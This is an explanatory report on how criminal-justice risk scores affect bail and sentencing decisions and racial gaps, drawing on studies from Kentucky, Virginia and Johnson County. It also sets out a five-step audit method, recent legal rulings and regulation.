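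Raji and Liu tested these ideas by simulating several judges with the Dane County data. Changing only how they distributed the scores among the judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-White women, and hardly at all for White men. Non-White women were only 8 percent of the defendants in the interim data, so estimates for them are imprecise in any case. Because the model determined how the simulated judges behaved, the simulation shows how far a trial could go wrong if the model is right, but it does not show that any real judge responds this way.

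The team that ran the Dane County trial checked whether scores in earlier cases affected later decisions and found no significant sign that they did. Raji and Liu reply that the check could not have detected the problem, because it compared different orders of the same cases, and in every order the judge had a report about half of the time. A judge who had got into the habit of ignoring occasional reports would have looked the same in every order.

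To address this, they propose randomizing judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see scores, some never do, and others see them in a set share of cases. Researchers could then observe how judges' responses change with exposure to the scores. Such a trial needs many judges, because with only a few, the difference between a strict judge and a lenient one could be mistaken for an effect of the score. The Dane County data cover only one judge, and most single counties have too few judges for such a trial. Statewide adoption, as in Kentucky and Virginia, exposes every judge to the tool in every case, but leaves no randomly chosen group without it.

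## Tools in use: what happened to confinement rates and gaps

When a state gives a risk tool to every judge at once, researchers have to compare its courts with the same courts before the change. To tell whether the racial gap in detention rates narrowed or widened, they need to know its size before the tool arrived. Suppose a court with a new tool detains 30 percent of Black defendants and 20 percent of White defendants. If it used to detain 40 and 25 percent, the gap has narrowed from 15 percentage points to 10. If it used to detain 25 and 18 percent, the gap has widened from 7 points to 10.

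Even with a baseline, a gap can shrink on one scale and grow on another. If the detention rate falls from 40 to 20 percent for Black defendants and from 20 to 8 percent for White defendants, the difference falls from 20 percentage points to 12, while the relative risk rises from 2 to 2.5.

Other changes also usually accompany a new tool. The law that introduces it may rewrite the bail rules, and prosecutors may start to file different charges. Stronger studies therefore include a comparison group of cases that the tool does not cover, much as Rose used people on unsupervised probation in North Carolina.

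### Kentucky's bail law

In 2011, Kentucky made a risk score a mandatory part of the bail decision. The law favored release without money bail for people rated low or moderate risk, but judges could still demand money. The state first used its own checklist and later the PSA. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson (2018) studied 1,030,732 Kentucky cases from 2009 to 2016. After the law took effect, judges released more Black and White defendants without money bail, and more people left jail within three days of booking. Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024) note in their review, *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments*, that White defendants gained more on both measures.

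The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, because judges were returning to their earlier habits. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. A study that ended a year after the law would have found a much larger effect than one that ended in 2016.

Stevenson found that White defendants gained more because of regional differences, not because the score favored them. Judges in rural areas, where most defendants are White, changed their practice more than judges in cities, where more defendants are Black.

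A new law can open a racial gap even if every judge treats the races alike, as in the earlier example of two counties. In an invented state, the rural counties have 900 White and 100 Black defendants, and the cities have 500 of each. Before the law, judges everywhere release half of all defendants without money bail, so there is no racial gap. Afterwards, rural judges release 70 percent and city judges 55 percent. Statewide, judges now release 905 of 1,400 White defendants (65 percent) and 345 of 600 Black defendants (58 percent). Both groups' release rates have risen, but there is now a gap of 7 points. If rural judges then drift back to 60 percent, the gap shrinks to about 2 points, although judges release fewer defendants of both races.

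In such a state, persuading city judges to follow the recommendations as often as rural judges do would close the gap, but changing the score would not. Still, a Black defendant in the city has gained less from the law than a White defendant with the same score in a rural area, and a statewide average correctly reflects that difference.

### One recommendation, two responses

Albright (2023) studied the effect of recommendations under the same reform and found that lenient recommendations increased the gap in how often Black and White defendants with identical risk scores received lenient bail.

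Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. In one version of the paper, she reports that a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 percent. If judges would otherwise have been lenient toward 40 of 100 borderline defendants, the recommendation would raise that number to between 52 and 56. She suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. If she is right, the wording that a legislature attaches to a score can change decisions even when the score gives the judge no new information.

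The wider gap at identical scores could have two causes. Individual judges may override the recommendation more often for Black defendants. Stevenson told Criminal Legal News (*Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*) that judges treated a moderate rating as low risk for White defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. Alternatively, the judges who see the most Black defendants may override more often for everyone, as in the invented state. Albright's findings support this second explanation: judges differed in how closely they followed recommendations, and this variation had unintended effects across racial groups. Both explanations could be true. Reviewing individual overrides would address the first, while the second requires comparing whole courts.

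Overrides are also frequent outside Kentucky. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges departed from the pretrial agency's release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time, according to *Judging Risk*, a law review article. In Florida's juvenile courts, Black youths were more likely than White youths to receive a harsher disposition than the official matrix recommended. Many overrides in the Dane County trial, however, were lenient.

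### Virginia's felony sentences

Virginia used risk scores after conviction to choose between confinement and an alternative. A 1994 law abolished parole, lengthened sentences for violent crimes, and required people to serve at least 85 percent of their terms. To free prison beds, the state also aimed to keep 25 percent of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Its sentencing commission built a tool to identify the quarter with the lowest risk of a new felony conviction within three years. Courts statewide began using it in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison.

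A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheet. If the score is below a cutoff, a ticked box on the cover page recommends an alternative punishment. The judge sees no estimate of the chance of reoffending.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared otherwise very similar people whose scores fell just above and just below the cutoff. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. Judges therefore took the tool's recommendation into account, although they followed it in only 44 percent of the cases that had one.

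The tool nevertheless did not reduce confinement overall. Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in cases the tool covered with the change in other felony cases. In the *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published paper, the chance of incarceration rose by 1 percentage point and sentences grew by about 4 percent, but neither change was clearly distinguishable from zero. These figures cover sentences imposed, not time served, though the 85 percent rule keeps the two close.

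The commission had meant the score only to make sentences more lenient, but judges seem to have treated an empty recommendation box as information too. Suppose 100 people get the recommendation and 300 do not. If judges keep ten more of the 100 out of jail but send ten more of the 300 there, the tool has changed 20 sentences without changing the number of people sent to jail.

A separate tool for sex offenses could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet after its introduction the chance of incarceration for people convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points and their sentences fell by about 24 percent. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score may have protected judges from public anger if a person they had treated leniently reoffended. Albright offers a similar explanation for Kentucky.

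Tulane University (2024) reported on another study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. The tool's recommendation made low-risk people 16 percent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes and 11 percent more likely for fraud. Judges appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. The gains for low-risk people do not show what happened to higher-risk people, so they are compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's result.

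Reoffending did not fall either. The share of people with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing rose by about 0.8 points, which could be chance. The share within three years of release rose by 1.6 points from a base of 14.8 percent, which is harder to attribute to chance. Stevenson and Doleac checked whether incarceration had made higher-risk people more likely to reoffend, which could have canceled out the benefit of confining them. They found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years.

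The tool was also about as accurate as the data allowed. Its AUC was 0.579, and a much more complex model that used more data, including race, reached only 0.591. The people it scored were hard to rank because they had all committed low-level nonviolent offenses and so were alike in many ways.

### Race, age and the recommendations judges ignored

In Virginia, Black defendants had higher risk scores than White defendants. Among defendants with the same guidelines sentence, White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be rated low risk. Prior incarceration, employment, gender and marital status contributed most to the gap. Age had an even larger effect. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, compared with 9 for five or more previous adult incarcerations. People aged 23 or over were 15 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than those under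 23.

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether these gaps carried over into sentences by comparing the change in the gap among covered cases with the change among other felony cases. They also simulated outcomes if judges had always followed the recommendation. In one version, every low-risk person avoids confinement. In the other, low-risk people with a recommended prison term get 12 months in jail, and other low-risk people avoid confinement. The table shows the effects on the chance of jail or prison, in percentage points.

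| | Observed | Always followed, no confinement for low risk | Always followed, short jail terms for some |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone the tool covered | +1 | −19 | −7 |
| Under 23, compared with older people | +4 to +5 | +12 | +8 |
| Black, compared with White | −3 to 0 | +3 | 0 |

The observed ranges come from analyses with different time periods and comparison groups. None of the racial estimates was distinguishable from zero, but the increase for young people was consistent. Following the tool strictly would have kept many more people out of jail. In the more lenient version, sentences would have fallen sharply for both races but more for White defendants, widening the proportional racial gap in sentence length.

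Judges' departures from the recommendations varied with defendants' race and age. Among people with the same score and the same guidelines sentence who came before the same judge, Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than others did, and people under 23 received sentences about 23 percent shorter than older people did. The racial difference barely changed when the researchers added a second estimate of risk that took race into account, so differences in predicted risk do not explain it. Judges may have known something about the cases that is missing from the records.

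In the half of courts where the box seemed to affect decisions most, the tool's arrival raised Black defendants' chance of incarceration by about 4 percentage points relative to White defendants and lengthened their sentences by about 17 percent. Stevenson and Doleac call this analysis exploratory, and the 4-point estimate is only marginally significant, but the results suggest that the gap widened in some courts even though the statewide average did not show it.

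Virginia also unintentionally tested whether a better-designed tool would help when it removed the socioeconomic factors, including employment and marital status, in 2013. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the revision changed incarceration, reoffending or racial disparities in sentences.

Judges' leniency toward young people matters because youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. Suppose a court can confine 200 of 1,000 people. The 1,000 include 200 people under 23 with a 40 percent risk of reoffending, 200 older people with long records and a 30 percent risk, and 600 others with a 10 percent risk. If only confinement prevents crime, confining the young group prevents reoffending by 80 people, and confining the older group prevents it by 60. A judge who confines the older group does worse by the tool's standard, even if the judge knows every person's risk exactly.

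An analyst could mistake judges' leniency toward young people for an error of prediction. Simulations published in 2018 by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that using an algorithm for detention decisions could cut crime by up to 24 percent without increasing the jail population. Stevenson and Doleac argue that such figures are too optimistic if part of the gain comes from confining young people whom judges have chosen to spare. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people are less mature and so less to blame, and at sentencing this is a lawful ground separate from risk.

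The same leniency limits both the harm a tool can do to young people and the crime it can prevent. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration, because judges had other objectives. Many also had little interest in the scores. In a survey of Virginia judges, only about half said they always or almost always considered the nonviolent risk score, and one judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics". Prosecutors shared responsibility, since most felony sentences followed guilty pleas and many came from negotiated agreements.

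### What the reviews count

Lawson and colleagues searched for studies of how risk tools affect racial and ethnic gaps in real decisions, and found 21 published up to 2023. By their count, ten found that a tool neither created nor worsened a gap, eight found a reduction, and three found an increase. Sixteen concerned decisions before a plea or verdict, and every study was American. The reviewers rated six studies as strong, seven as moderate and eight as weak. They conclude that there is enough evidence to support using such tools.

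The counts look less favorable to the tools once the studies are sorted by what each one compared.

| What the study compared | Studies | What it can show about the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both groups, with and without the tool | 11 | Narrowed in 2, widened in 2, no clear overall change in 7 |
| Only minority defendants, before and after | 2 | Nothing, because there is no second group |
| Both groups, after adoption only | 6 | Nothing, because there is no baseline |
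| Simulated decisions | 2 | What might happen if officials followed the tool |

The reviewers' eight "beneficial" studies include Albright's earlier paper on 383,080 Kentucky cases. Money bail became less common for both races, but it fell more for White defendants, so the racial gap grew. One of the simulations also forecast larger gains for White defendants. Another of the eight examined only Black youths in Louisiana and found about as many in detention after the tool was introduced as before. The label "beneficial" therefore covers both reductions in confinement and reductions in disparity.

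The three studies that the reviewers count as finding disparate impact need the same careful reading. In the Kansas study of probation sentences described earlier, low-risk White people received the longer sentences. A Kentucky study found that moderate and high scores raised Black defendants' odds of money bail relative to White defendants', but it had no data from before the tool. The Virginia study found no change statewide.

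The two studies that found a narrower gap also differ in strength. An Oregon study of juvenile detention from 2000 evaluated a tool introduced as part of a wider reform, which included alternatives to detention, so the tool may not have caused the change. A 2020 dissertation on 143,092 Texas cases is better evidence, and Lawson and colleagues rated it strong. Before the tool, non-White and Hispanic defendants were 40 percent more likely than White defendants to stay in jail before trial. Adopting the tool reduced that gap and the gap in release without money bail.

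Both studies that found a wider gap examine the same 2011 Kentucky law, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

A 2019 review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues was more cautious. It found six studies of restrictive placements (detention, imprisonment and decisions about release from secure facilities). Five reported that fewer people from minority groups were confined after a tool was introduced, but only two found that the gap had shrunk. Because most of the studies were weak, the review concluded that there was no strong evidence either way. The newer review has more than three times as many studies, but few of them track both groups before and after adoption with good controls, so the earlier conclusion still seems right about gaps.

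### Do tools widen gaps or close them?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) conclude in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that common prediction models such as COMPAS amplify the racial bias in their data rather than just reproduce it. They analyzed the Broward County data with methods designed to separate the effect of race from the effects of other factors.

If they are right, that is a serious fault in a tool. But their analysis concerns predictions, and a wider gap in predictions becomes a wider gap in confinement only if judges follow the scores and were less biased without them. An Indiana study of 7,204 cases found predictive bias by race in the tool, yet adopting it increased release without money bail for both Black and White defendants and did not widen the existing gaps in release decisions. Lawson and colleagues rated this study strong as well.

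The better evidence that tools can widen gaps comes from how officials respond to them. In Kentucky, the gap grew because some judges and regions followed lenient recommendations more than others. In the Virginia courts that relied most on the score, it grew partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges gave them longer sentences than other defendants with the same score. These findings support the narrower claim that a tool can widen a gap when judges apply its recommendations unevenly.

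The claim that tools close gaps relies heavily on simulations. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that an algorithm could lower both crime and racial disparities, but they assumed it would replace the judge. Virginia's judges kept their discretion, and the racial gap there would not have closed even if they had always followed the tool. The Texas dissertation shows that a gap can narrow in practice, but similar results have not appeared often enough to make this the expected outcome.

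A finding of no detectable change also doesn't rule out a real change. In the Virginia analysis with the longest follow-up, which covered 96,436 cases, the estimated effect on Black defendants' sentences relative to White defendants' was an increase of about 4 percent, with a margin of error from a decrease of about 3 percent to an increase of about 12 percent. Most of the other studies that found no detectable change were much smaller, and a county that relied on one of them could easily miss a change of several percentage points in its own gap.

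## How to evaluate a risk tool when the score and the decision are measured separately

A county can check its own risk tool instead of relying on studies from elsewhere. It needs to measure the scores, the decisions and the effects of those decisions separately, because each kind of fault has a different remedy. For example, if judges treat people with equal scores unequally, training the judges might help, but a more accurate score will not. The table lists the five steps of an audit.

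| Step | Quantity to compute | Data needed | What a failure calls for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Calibration | Rearrest rate among released people with the same score, by group | Scores, release dates, later arrests | A new score |
| 2. Decisions at the same score | Share of people with the same score whom the court confines, by group | Scores and decisions for everyone | A new rule or a change in practice |
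| 3. Overrides | Share of release recommendations that end in confinement, and share of confinement recommendations that end in release, by group | The recommendation the judge saw, the decision, the reason | A change in practice, or a new rule if judges reject most recommendations |
| 4. Change since the tool arrived | Change in the gaps from steps 2 and 3, minus the change in similar cases without the tool | Scores for old cases, or a random set of cases without the score | A different way of using the tool, or its withdrawal |
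| 5. Effect of the measure | Outcomes of people who received the measure, minus outcomes of similar people who did not | A randomized trial or natural experiment | A different measure |

A county can do all of this without knowing the tool's formula, which companies often keep secret. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* that even an expert witness in a New York case could examine COMPAS only under strict confidentiality rules. The formula matters when a score fails step 1 and someone has to repair it.

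### Groups A and B again

The invented groups A and B, of 1,000 people each, show how a score can pass an evaluation while the decisions fail. Suppose the three risk bands are a tool's scores, and the court has tracked what happened to everyone it released.

| Score | Rearrested after release, A | Rearrested after release, B | Confined, A | Confined, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 45 of 450 (10%) | 32 of 320 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
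| 30% | 54 of 180 (30%) | 36 of 120 (30%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| 60% | 24 of 40 (60%) | 27 of 45 (60%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 255 of 300 (85%) |

The score passes step 1 because each band has the same rearrest rate in both groups. But this is weak evidence about the top band, where the court released only 40 people from A and 45 from B. If the true rates there were 60 percent for A and 50 percent for B, a test on samples this small would usually fail to detect the difference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the court would need about 385 released people from the top band of each group. At its present release rate, the court would have to see about 9,600 members of A to release that many from the top band.

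Confinement adds more uncertainty. In the middle band, the true rate could be anywhere from 18 to 58 percent in A and from 12 to 72 percent in B, depending on what the confined people would have done if released. An audit should publish these ranges next to the observed rates. A large court with randomly assigned judges can narrow the ranges by looking at the most lenient judges, as the New York bail study did.

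Step 2 has no such problem, since the court made a decision about everyone. B's confinement rate is higher by 10 points in the lowest band, 20 in the middle and 5 at the top. If the court had applied A's rates to B, it would have released 115 more members of B, with 40 in the lowest band, 60 in the middle and 15 at the top. Chance could easily explain the 5-point gap at the top, but not the other two. The court should therefore look first at its decisions about people in the lowest and middle bands.

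A new score would not fix this gap, because the scores are already right. Lowering B's scores until the confinement rates matched would make the score fail step 1, and a judge who learned of the adjustment could reverse it. The court has to break down each band by county, charge and judge to find where the gap arises. If the gap comes from one written rule, such as automatic detention for a particular charge, the court or legislature can change the rule. If it remains among people whom the rules treat alike, judges need to change how they decide. At sentencing, the comparison should also match people on the seriousness of the offense.

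### Overrides and the baseline

To count overrides, the court needs a rule that assigns a recommendation to each score. Suppose the rule is to confine everyone in the top band and release everyone else. Judges confined 170 of the 800 people in A recommended for release (21 percent) and 260 of the 700 in B (37 percent). They released 20 percent of the people in A recommended for confinement, but only 15 percent of those in B. Judges thus made harsh exceptions more often and lenient ones less often for B. B has relatively more people in the middle band, but this explains little of the difference in harsh exceptions. If judges had confined people in each band at the same rates as in A, they would have confined 23 percent of the people in B recommended for release.

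An audit that ignored the direction of overrides could miss unequal treatment. If judges confined 200 people in one group against the recommendation and released 200 people in another group of the same size against it, the two override rates would be equal.

Some overrides are a sign that a tool is working as intended. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) reports that the state's Department of Corrections expected staff to disagree with the score in about 10 percent of cases, because of circumstances the tool does not capture. A much higher rate, such as the 66 percent in Harris County, means that the recommendations have little influence or that judges disagree with the policy behind them.

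Judges' reasons help show which remedy fits. Suppose judges often cite the lack of a stable address when they confine people in the middle band. The court can check whether released people without an address are rearrested more often than others with the same score. If they are, the tool's developers can add the factor to the score. If not, the court can tell judges to stop using it. This requires judges to record their reasons at the time and the court to keep the score they saw, since staff may have altered it.

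In step 4, the court has to estimate what it would have decided without the tool. It can score old cases with the tool and count how often judges' decisions differed from what the tool would have recommended. Suppose judges confined 50 percent of A's middle band and 65 percent of B's before the tool, and now confine 40 and 60 percent. Confinement has fallen for both groups, but the gap has grown from 15 points to 20. Over the same period, the gap in similar cases that the tool does not cover grew from 15 points to 18. The tool therefore widened the gap by an estimated 2 points (5 − 3), so withdrawing it would leave most of the 20-point gap in place.

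Kentucky shows why the baseline should go back several years. In Stevenson's figures, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report them, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to be detained before the 2011 law. The gap later shrank and then reversed, partly because release rates outside rural areas dropped from about 70 percent in January 2010 to 55 percent in January 2016. A study that began in 2016 would have found less detention in rural areas but missed that the drop in releases elsewhere was part of the reason. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose after the law, so an audit should compare both decisions and outcomes with the baseline.

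### What risk scores leave out

A tool can pass the first four steps even if the intervention that follows a high score does no good, because an ordinary score does not estimate how much an intervention would change a person's risk. Suppose a counseling program lowers the risk of rearrest from 60 to 57 percent for people in the top band and from 30 to 20 percent for people in the middle band. Assigning 100 places by risk ranking would give them to the top band and prevent 3 people from being rearrested, while giving them to the middle band would prevent 10.

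In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) argue that the main fault of risk tools is their purpose, more than their bias or inaccuracy. The statistical tools that spread from the 1970s relied on age and criminal record, which no program can change. A high score could therefore be a reason not to release someone, but it didn't show how to lower the risk. Later tools added factors such as employment and drug use, partly to guide treatment, but their developers still chose those factors mostly because they correlated with rearrest.

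A factor that correlates with rearrest may be the wrong one to treat. Barabas and colleagues give an example from the researchers Seth Prins and Adam Reich. Intensive policing leads to more arrests and makes people resent the police. Resentment then predicts rearrest, so a tool may list "antisocial" attitudes as a need to treat. But a program that changed those attitudes would not reduce arrests if the policing stayed the same. A real cause can also fail to correlate with rearrest. If nearly everyone in the system is poor, poverty cannot predict which of them will be rearrested, so a developer would leave it out of the tool, even if relieving poverty would reduce crime among all of them.

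Barabas and colleagues propose using statistical models to suggest possible causes, then testing interventions in randomized trials. Where trials are impractical or unethical, they would compare similar people who received different treatment. They also apply the argument to bail, citing research in which high bail, which often leads to detention, increased reoffending in the long term. Detention could therefore prevent arrests for a few weeks but cause more arrests over several years, and an audit that stopped at the trial date would count only the benefit.

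Prediction is still necessary, even though the case for step 5 is strong. Judges must decide today about people no randomized trial has covered. Barabas and colleagues cite a survey in which only 16 percent of evaluations of criminal justice interventions used randomized experiments. The law also makes risk a ground for pretrial detention, so judges will estimate it with or without a tool. A randomized trial usually gives an average effect, but an agency with limited places must still decide whom to help. A risk score is one way to choose, provided that someone checks whether people with high scores benefit most.

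### A score used to offer help

*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check in Johnson County, Kansas. A crisis team at the county's mental health center could contact about 100 extra people a month. Researchers built a model from jail, police, ambulance, health and mental health records to predict who would return to jail within a year. It scored about 27,000 people released from jail in the previous three years. About 8,000 of them lived in the county and had a history of mental health needs. In a test on past data, 82 of the 100 people with the highest scores were back in jail within a year. Ranking people by their number of bookings in the previous year would have identified about 73 such people.

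The researchers suspected that the people at highest risk would not necessarily benefit most from outreach, because their problems might be too severe for a phone call and a visit to make much difference. They therefore randomly assigned people to a group eligible for outreach or a control group that received only the usual services. From May 2019 to January 2020, the crisis team contacted people from the top, middle and bottom of the risk ranking without knowing where each person ranked.

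The outreach had small and inconsistent effects on arrest and jail among people at middle and low risk. The table shows the results for the highest-risk people over the following year. The last column gives the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome, highest-risk people | Control group | Estimated effect of outreach | 95 percent range |
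| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the center's services | 16% | +10.8 points | +4 to +18 |
| Ambulance call | 17% | −2.9 points | −9 to +3 |
| Arrest in the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | −13 to +1 |
| New jail booking | 51% | −3.7 points | −13 to +5 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | −25 to +2 |

The outreach clearly led more people to use mental health services. The effects on arrest and jail point toward a benefit, but each could be due to chance. The estimates include everyone the program selected, even people the team never reached, so they measure the effect of running the program in a county. The study gives two sizes for the trial, 3,221 people in the text and 1,523 in a table of the groups, and the margins of error fit the smaller number. The pandemic reduced jail bookings by about 40 percent and replaced some visits with letters. The trial is a reason to run a larger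 one, but it is only modest evidence that outreach keeps people out of jail.

The program also had a racial gap that an audit designed for confinement could miss. Rodolfa and colleagues had found in earlier work that, among people who did return to jail, the model selected White people for outreach at a 50 percent higher rate than non-White people. Using a score to confine people does the most wrong to those who would have stayed out of trouble, while using it to offer help fails those who needed help and did not get it. For an outreach program, the relevant measure to compare is therefore recall, the share of people in need whom the program selects.

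Separate score cut-offs for each group removed the gap in recall without reducing precision, the share of selected people who did return to jail. In an invented example, 160 White and 160 non-White people will return to jail, and a program has 100 places. A single cut-off selects 48 White and 32 non-White people who will return, along with 20 people who will not, so recall is 30 percent for White people and 20 percent for non-White people. Raising the cut-off for White people and lowering it for non-White people could select 40 people from each group who will return. Recall would then be 25 percent for both groups, and precision would still be 80 percent. This works when the people who lose a place are about as likely to return to jail as those who gain one.

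With separate cut-offs, two people with the same score may be treated differently because of race, which would be a failure under step 2. For detention, this would mean jail for some people. For outreach, it means that some people near the cut-off miss an extra offer of help, though they can still get the usual services. The case for separate cut-offs is therefore stronger when the intervention is a benefit.

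Arrest bias also has a different effect here, because the program aimed to keep people out of jail and still wanted to reach those who were likely to return because of heavy policing. But outreach might help them less, since a mental health visit cannot change where the police patrol. This is still an open question because Rodolfa and colleagues did not publish effects by race. They also found that the model was less accurate for Black people with middle and low scores. If later trials show that people with middle scores benefit more, the county will need to recheck its cut-offs.

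### Equal treatment when the causes of risk are unjust

Suppose the court in the A and B example corrects its practice by applying A's confinement rates to everyone. It then passes step 2, but it still confines 40 percent of B and 33 percent of A, because more of B's members have high scores. If those scores reflect bad housing, unemployment or past discrimination, a critic can object that the court is confining B's members because of conditions they did not choose. Auditors who test for equal treatment at equal risk will not count this as a fault.

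Courts control decisions but cannot provide housing or jobs, and ignoring real differences in risk would harm victims, as Mayson warned. These are good reasons to keep step 2 as the test of whether judges are treating people alike. They do not justify every rule that passes the test, because courts also control how much confinement they use. If the court cut the confinement rate in the top band from 80 to 50 percent for both groups, it would confine 27 percent of A and 31 percent of B. The gap would shrink from 7 points to 4, and nobody's treatment would depend on their group. The drawback would be serious, since the court would release 150 more people across the two groups and police would rearrest about 90 of them, unless supervision or treatment lowered their risk.

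The argument that courts cannot change the causes of risk is weaker when those causes include earlier court decisions, such as a detention that caused someone to lose a job.

Many people seem to care about the cause of a difference between groups as well as its size. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about an invented cancer-detection model that was more accurate for one racial group than another. Participants were more willing to accept the difference when they attributed it to one group's cases being harder to diagnose than when they attributed it to skewed data. They came mostly from a university and data science networks and judged a medical tool, so the result may not apply to courts.

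Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute the assumption that making scores more equal makes the public less safe. They compared a standard model of the Broward County data with one adjusted to rate Black people and others high risk at nearly the same rate. Judged by rearrests, the adjusted model was worse. It wrongly rated only 3 people high risk, compared with 90 for the standard model, but it missed 421 people who were rearrested, compared with 231. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that missing these extra 190 people does not necessarily make the public less safe, because safety depends on crime, especially violent crime, and police arrest Black people more readily than White people for the same conduct. If the adjustment only cancels out that bias, it does not reduce public safety.

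The principle is right, and it applies to every estimate of the "cost of fairness" that uses arrests, including the estimate that equal detention rates in Broward would raise violent crime by 9 percent. But nobody measured actual offending, so we cannot tell from the data whether the adjustment matched the bias. Of the additional 190 people, 143 were Black. Heavier policing of Black people cannot explain the other 47, though some of them may be Hispanic and also face heavier policing. A model that wrongly flags only 3 people probably rates very few people high risk, which would make the groups look equal almost automatically. The cost of the adjustment is therefore unknown, and could be well above zero. A court could learn more by repeating step 1 with outcomes that depend less on police discretion, such as arrests for robbery and serious assault.

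### What the law requires

Existing law covers only parts of such an audit. *Loomis* is the leading American case on risk scores at sentencing. Prosecutors alleged that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included a COMPAS chart showing high risk on all three scales, and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to incarcerate someone. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk scores. The two sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

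Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula, that the scores described groups and not him, and that the tool used gender. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments and upheld the sentence, but it set conditions. A presentence report with COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

- the company keeps its method secret
- no study has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
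- some studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many minority defendants high risk
- the tool needs constant monitoring and updating

Judges may use the score to divert low-risk people from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely in the community, and to set the terms of supervision. They may not use it to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to send someone to prison, and it cannot be the deciding factor in judging whether community supervision is safe.

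These limits are hard to apply because deciding that someone cannot be supervised safely often amounts to choosing prison. The trial judge said that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the scores, which nobody can check in a single case. A court system could use step 4 to check such claims across many cases. *Loomis* does not require this check. The court said that places using such tools must be able to monitor their accuracy (step 1), but its order to judges concerned warnings and limits on use.

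Federal law offers little protection against unequal effects that nobody intended. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an unequal racial impact does not by itself violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Nguyen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), where the Court required people claiming that prosecutors had singled them out by race to show that similar people of another race had not been prosecuted. Step 2 makes a similar comparison for judges, although a gap at the same score would not prove intent.

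Until recently, regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred organizations that received federal money, including many police and corrections agencies, from using methods with a discriminatory effect. Private citizens could not sue under those regulations after the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, so enforcement depended on the government. The Department of Justice (2025) deleted the disparate-impact provisions from its own regulations on December 10, 2025, with immediate effect, and announced that it would pursue only intentional discrimination under Title VI. It argued that the old rules went beyond the statute and pushed agencies to take race into account.

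According to *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*, by the law firm Thompson Coburn, an executive order in April 2025 had already told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The change does not forbid audits. *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*, by the law firm Pillsbury, cites the attorney general's July 2025 guidance, which recommended checking the racial impact of neutral criteria. So as of December 2025, a defendant who objected to a risk tool's unintended effects had to rely mainly on state law, such as the protections in California and Illinois. Nguyen and colleagues cite a section of California's Penal Code that regulates the quality of risk tools by comparing results between groups, but they found little in American law that requires tools to treat similar individuals alike.

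Separate cut-offs by race, like those that closed the gap in Johnson County's outreach data, carry a legal risk. When a government agency treats people differently by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and the narrowest possible means. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's argument that using race to decide which other factors a tool should include differs from this and is not necessarily unlawful. An agency could also avoid this legal question by adding enough places for the program to reach most people in need.

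The European Union's AI Act regulates the tools themselves. It bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It classes other AI systems as high-risk if law enforcement authorities, including bodies that carry out criminal sentences, use them to assess the risk of offending or reoffending. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, keep records, test accuracy, and design the system so that a person can override it. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A simple checklist with hand-chosen points may fall outside the Act's definition of AI, even if a judge uses it in the same way.
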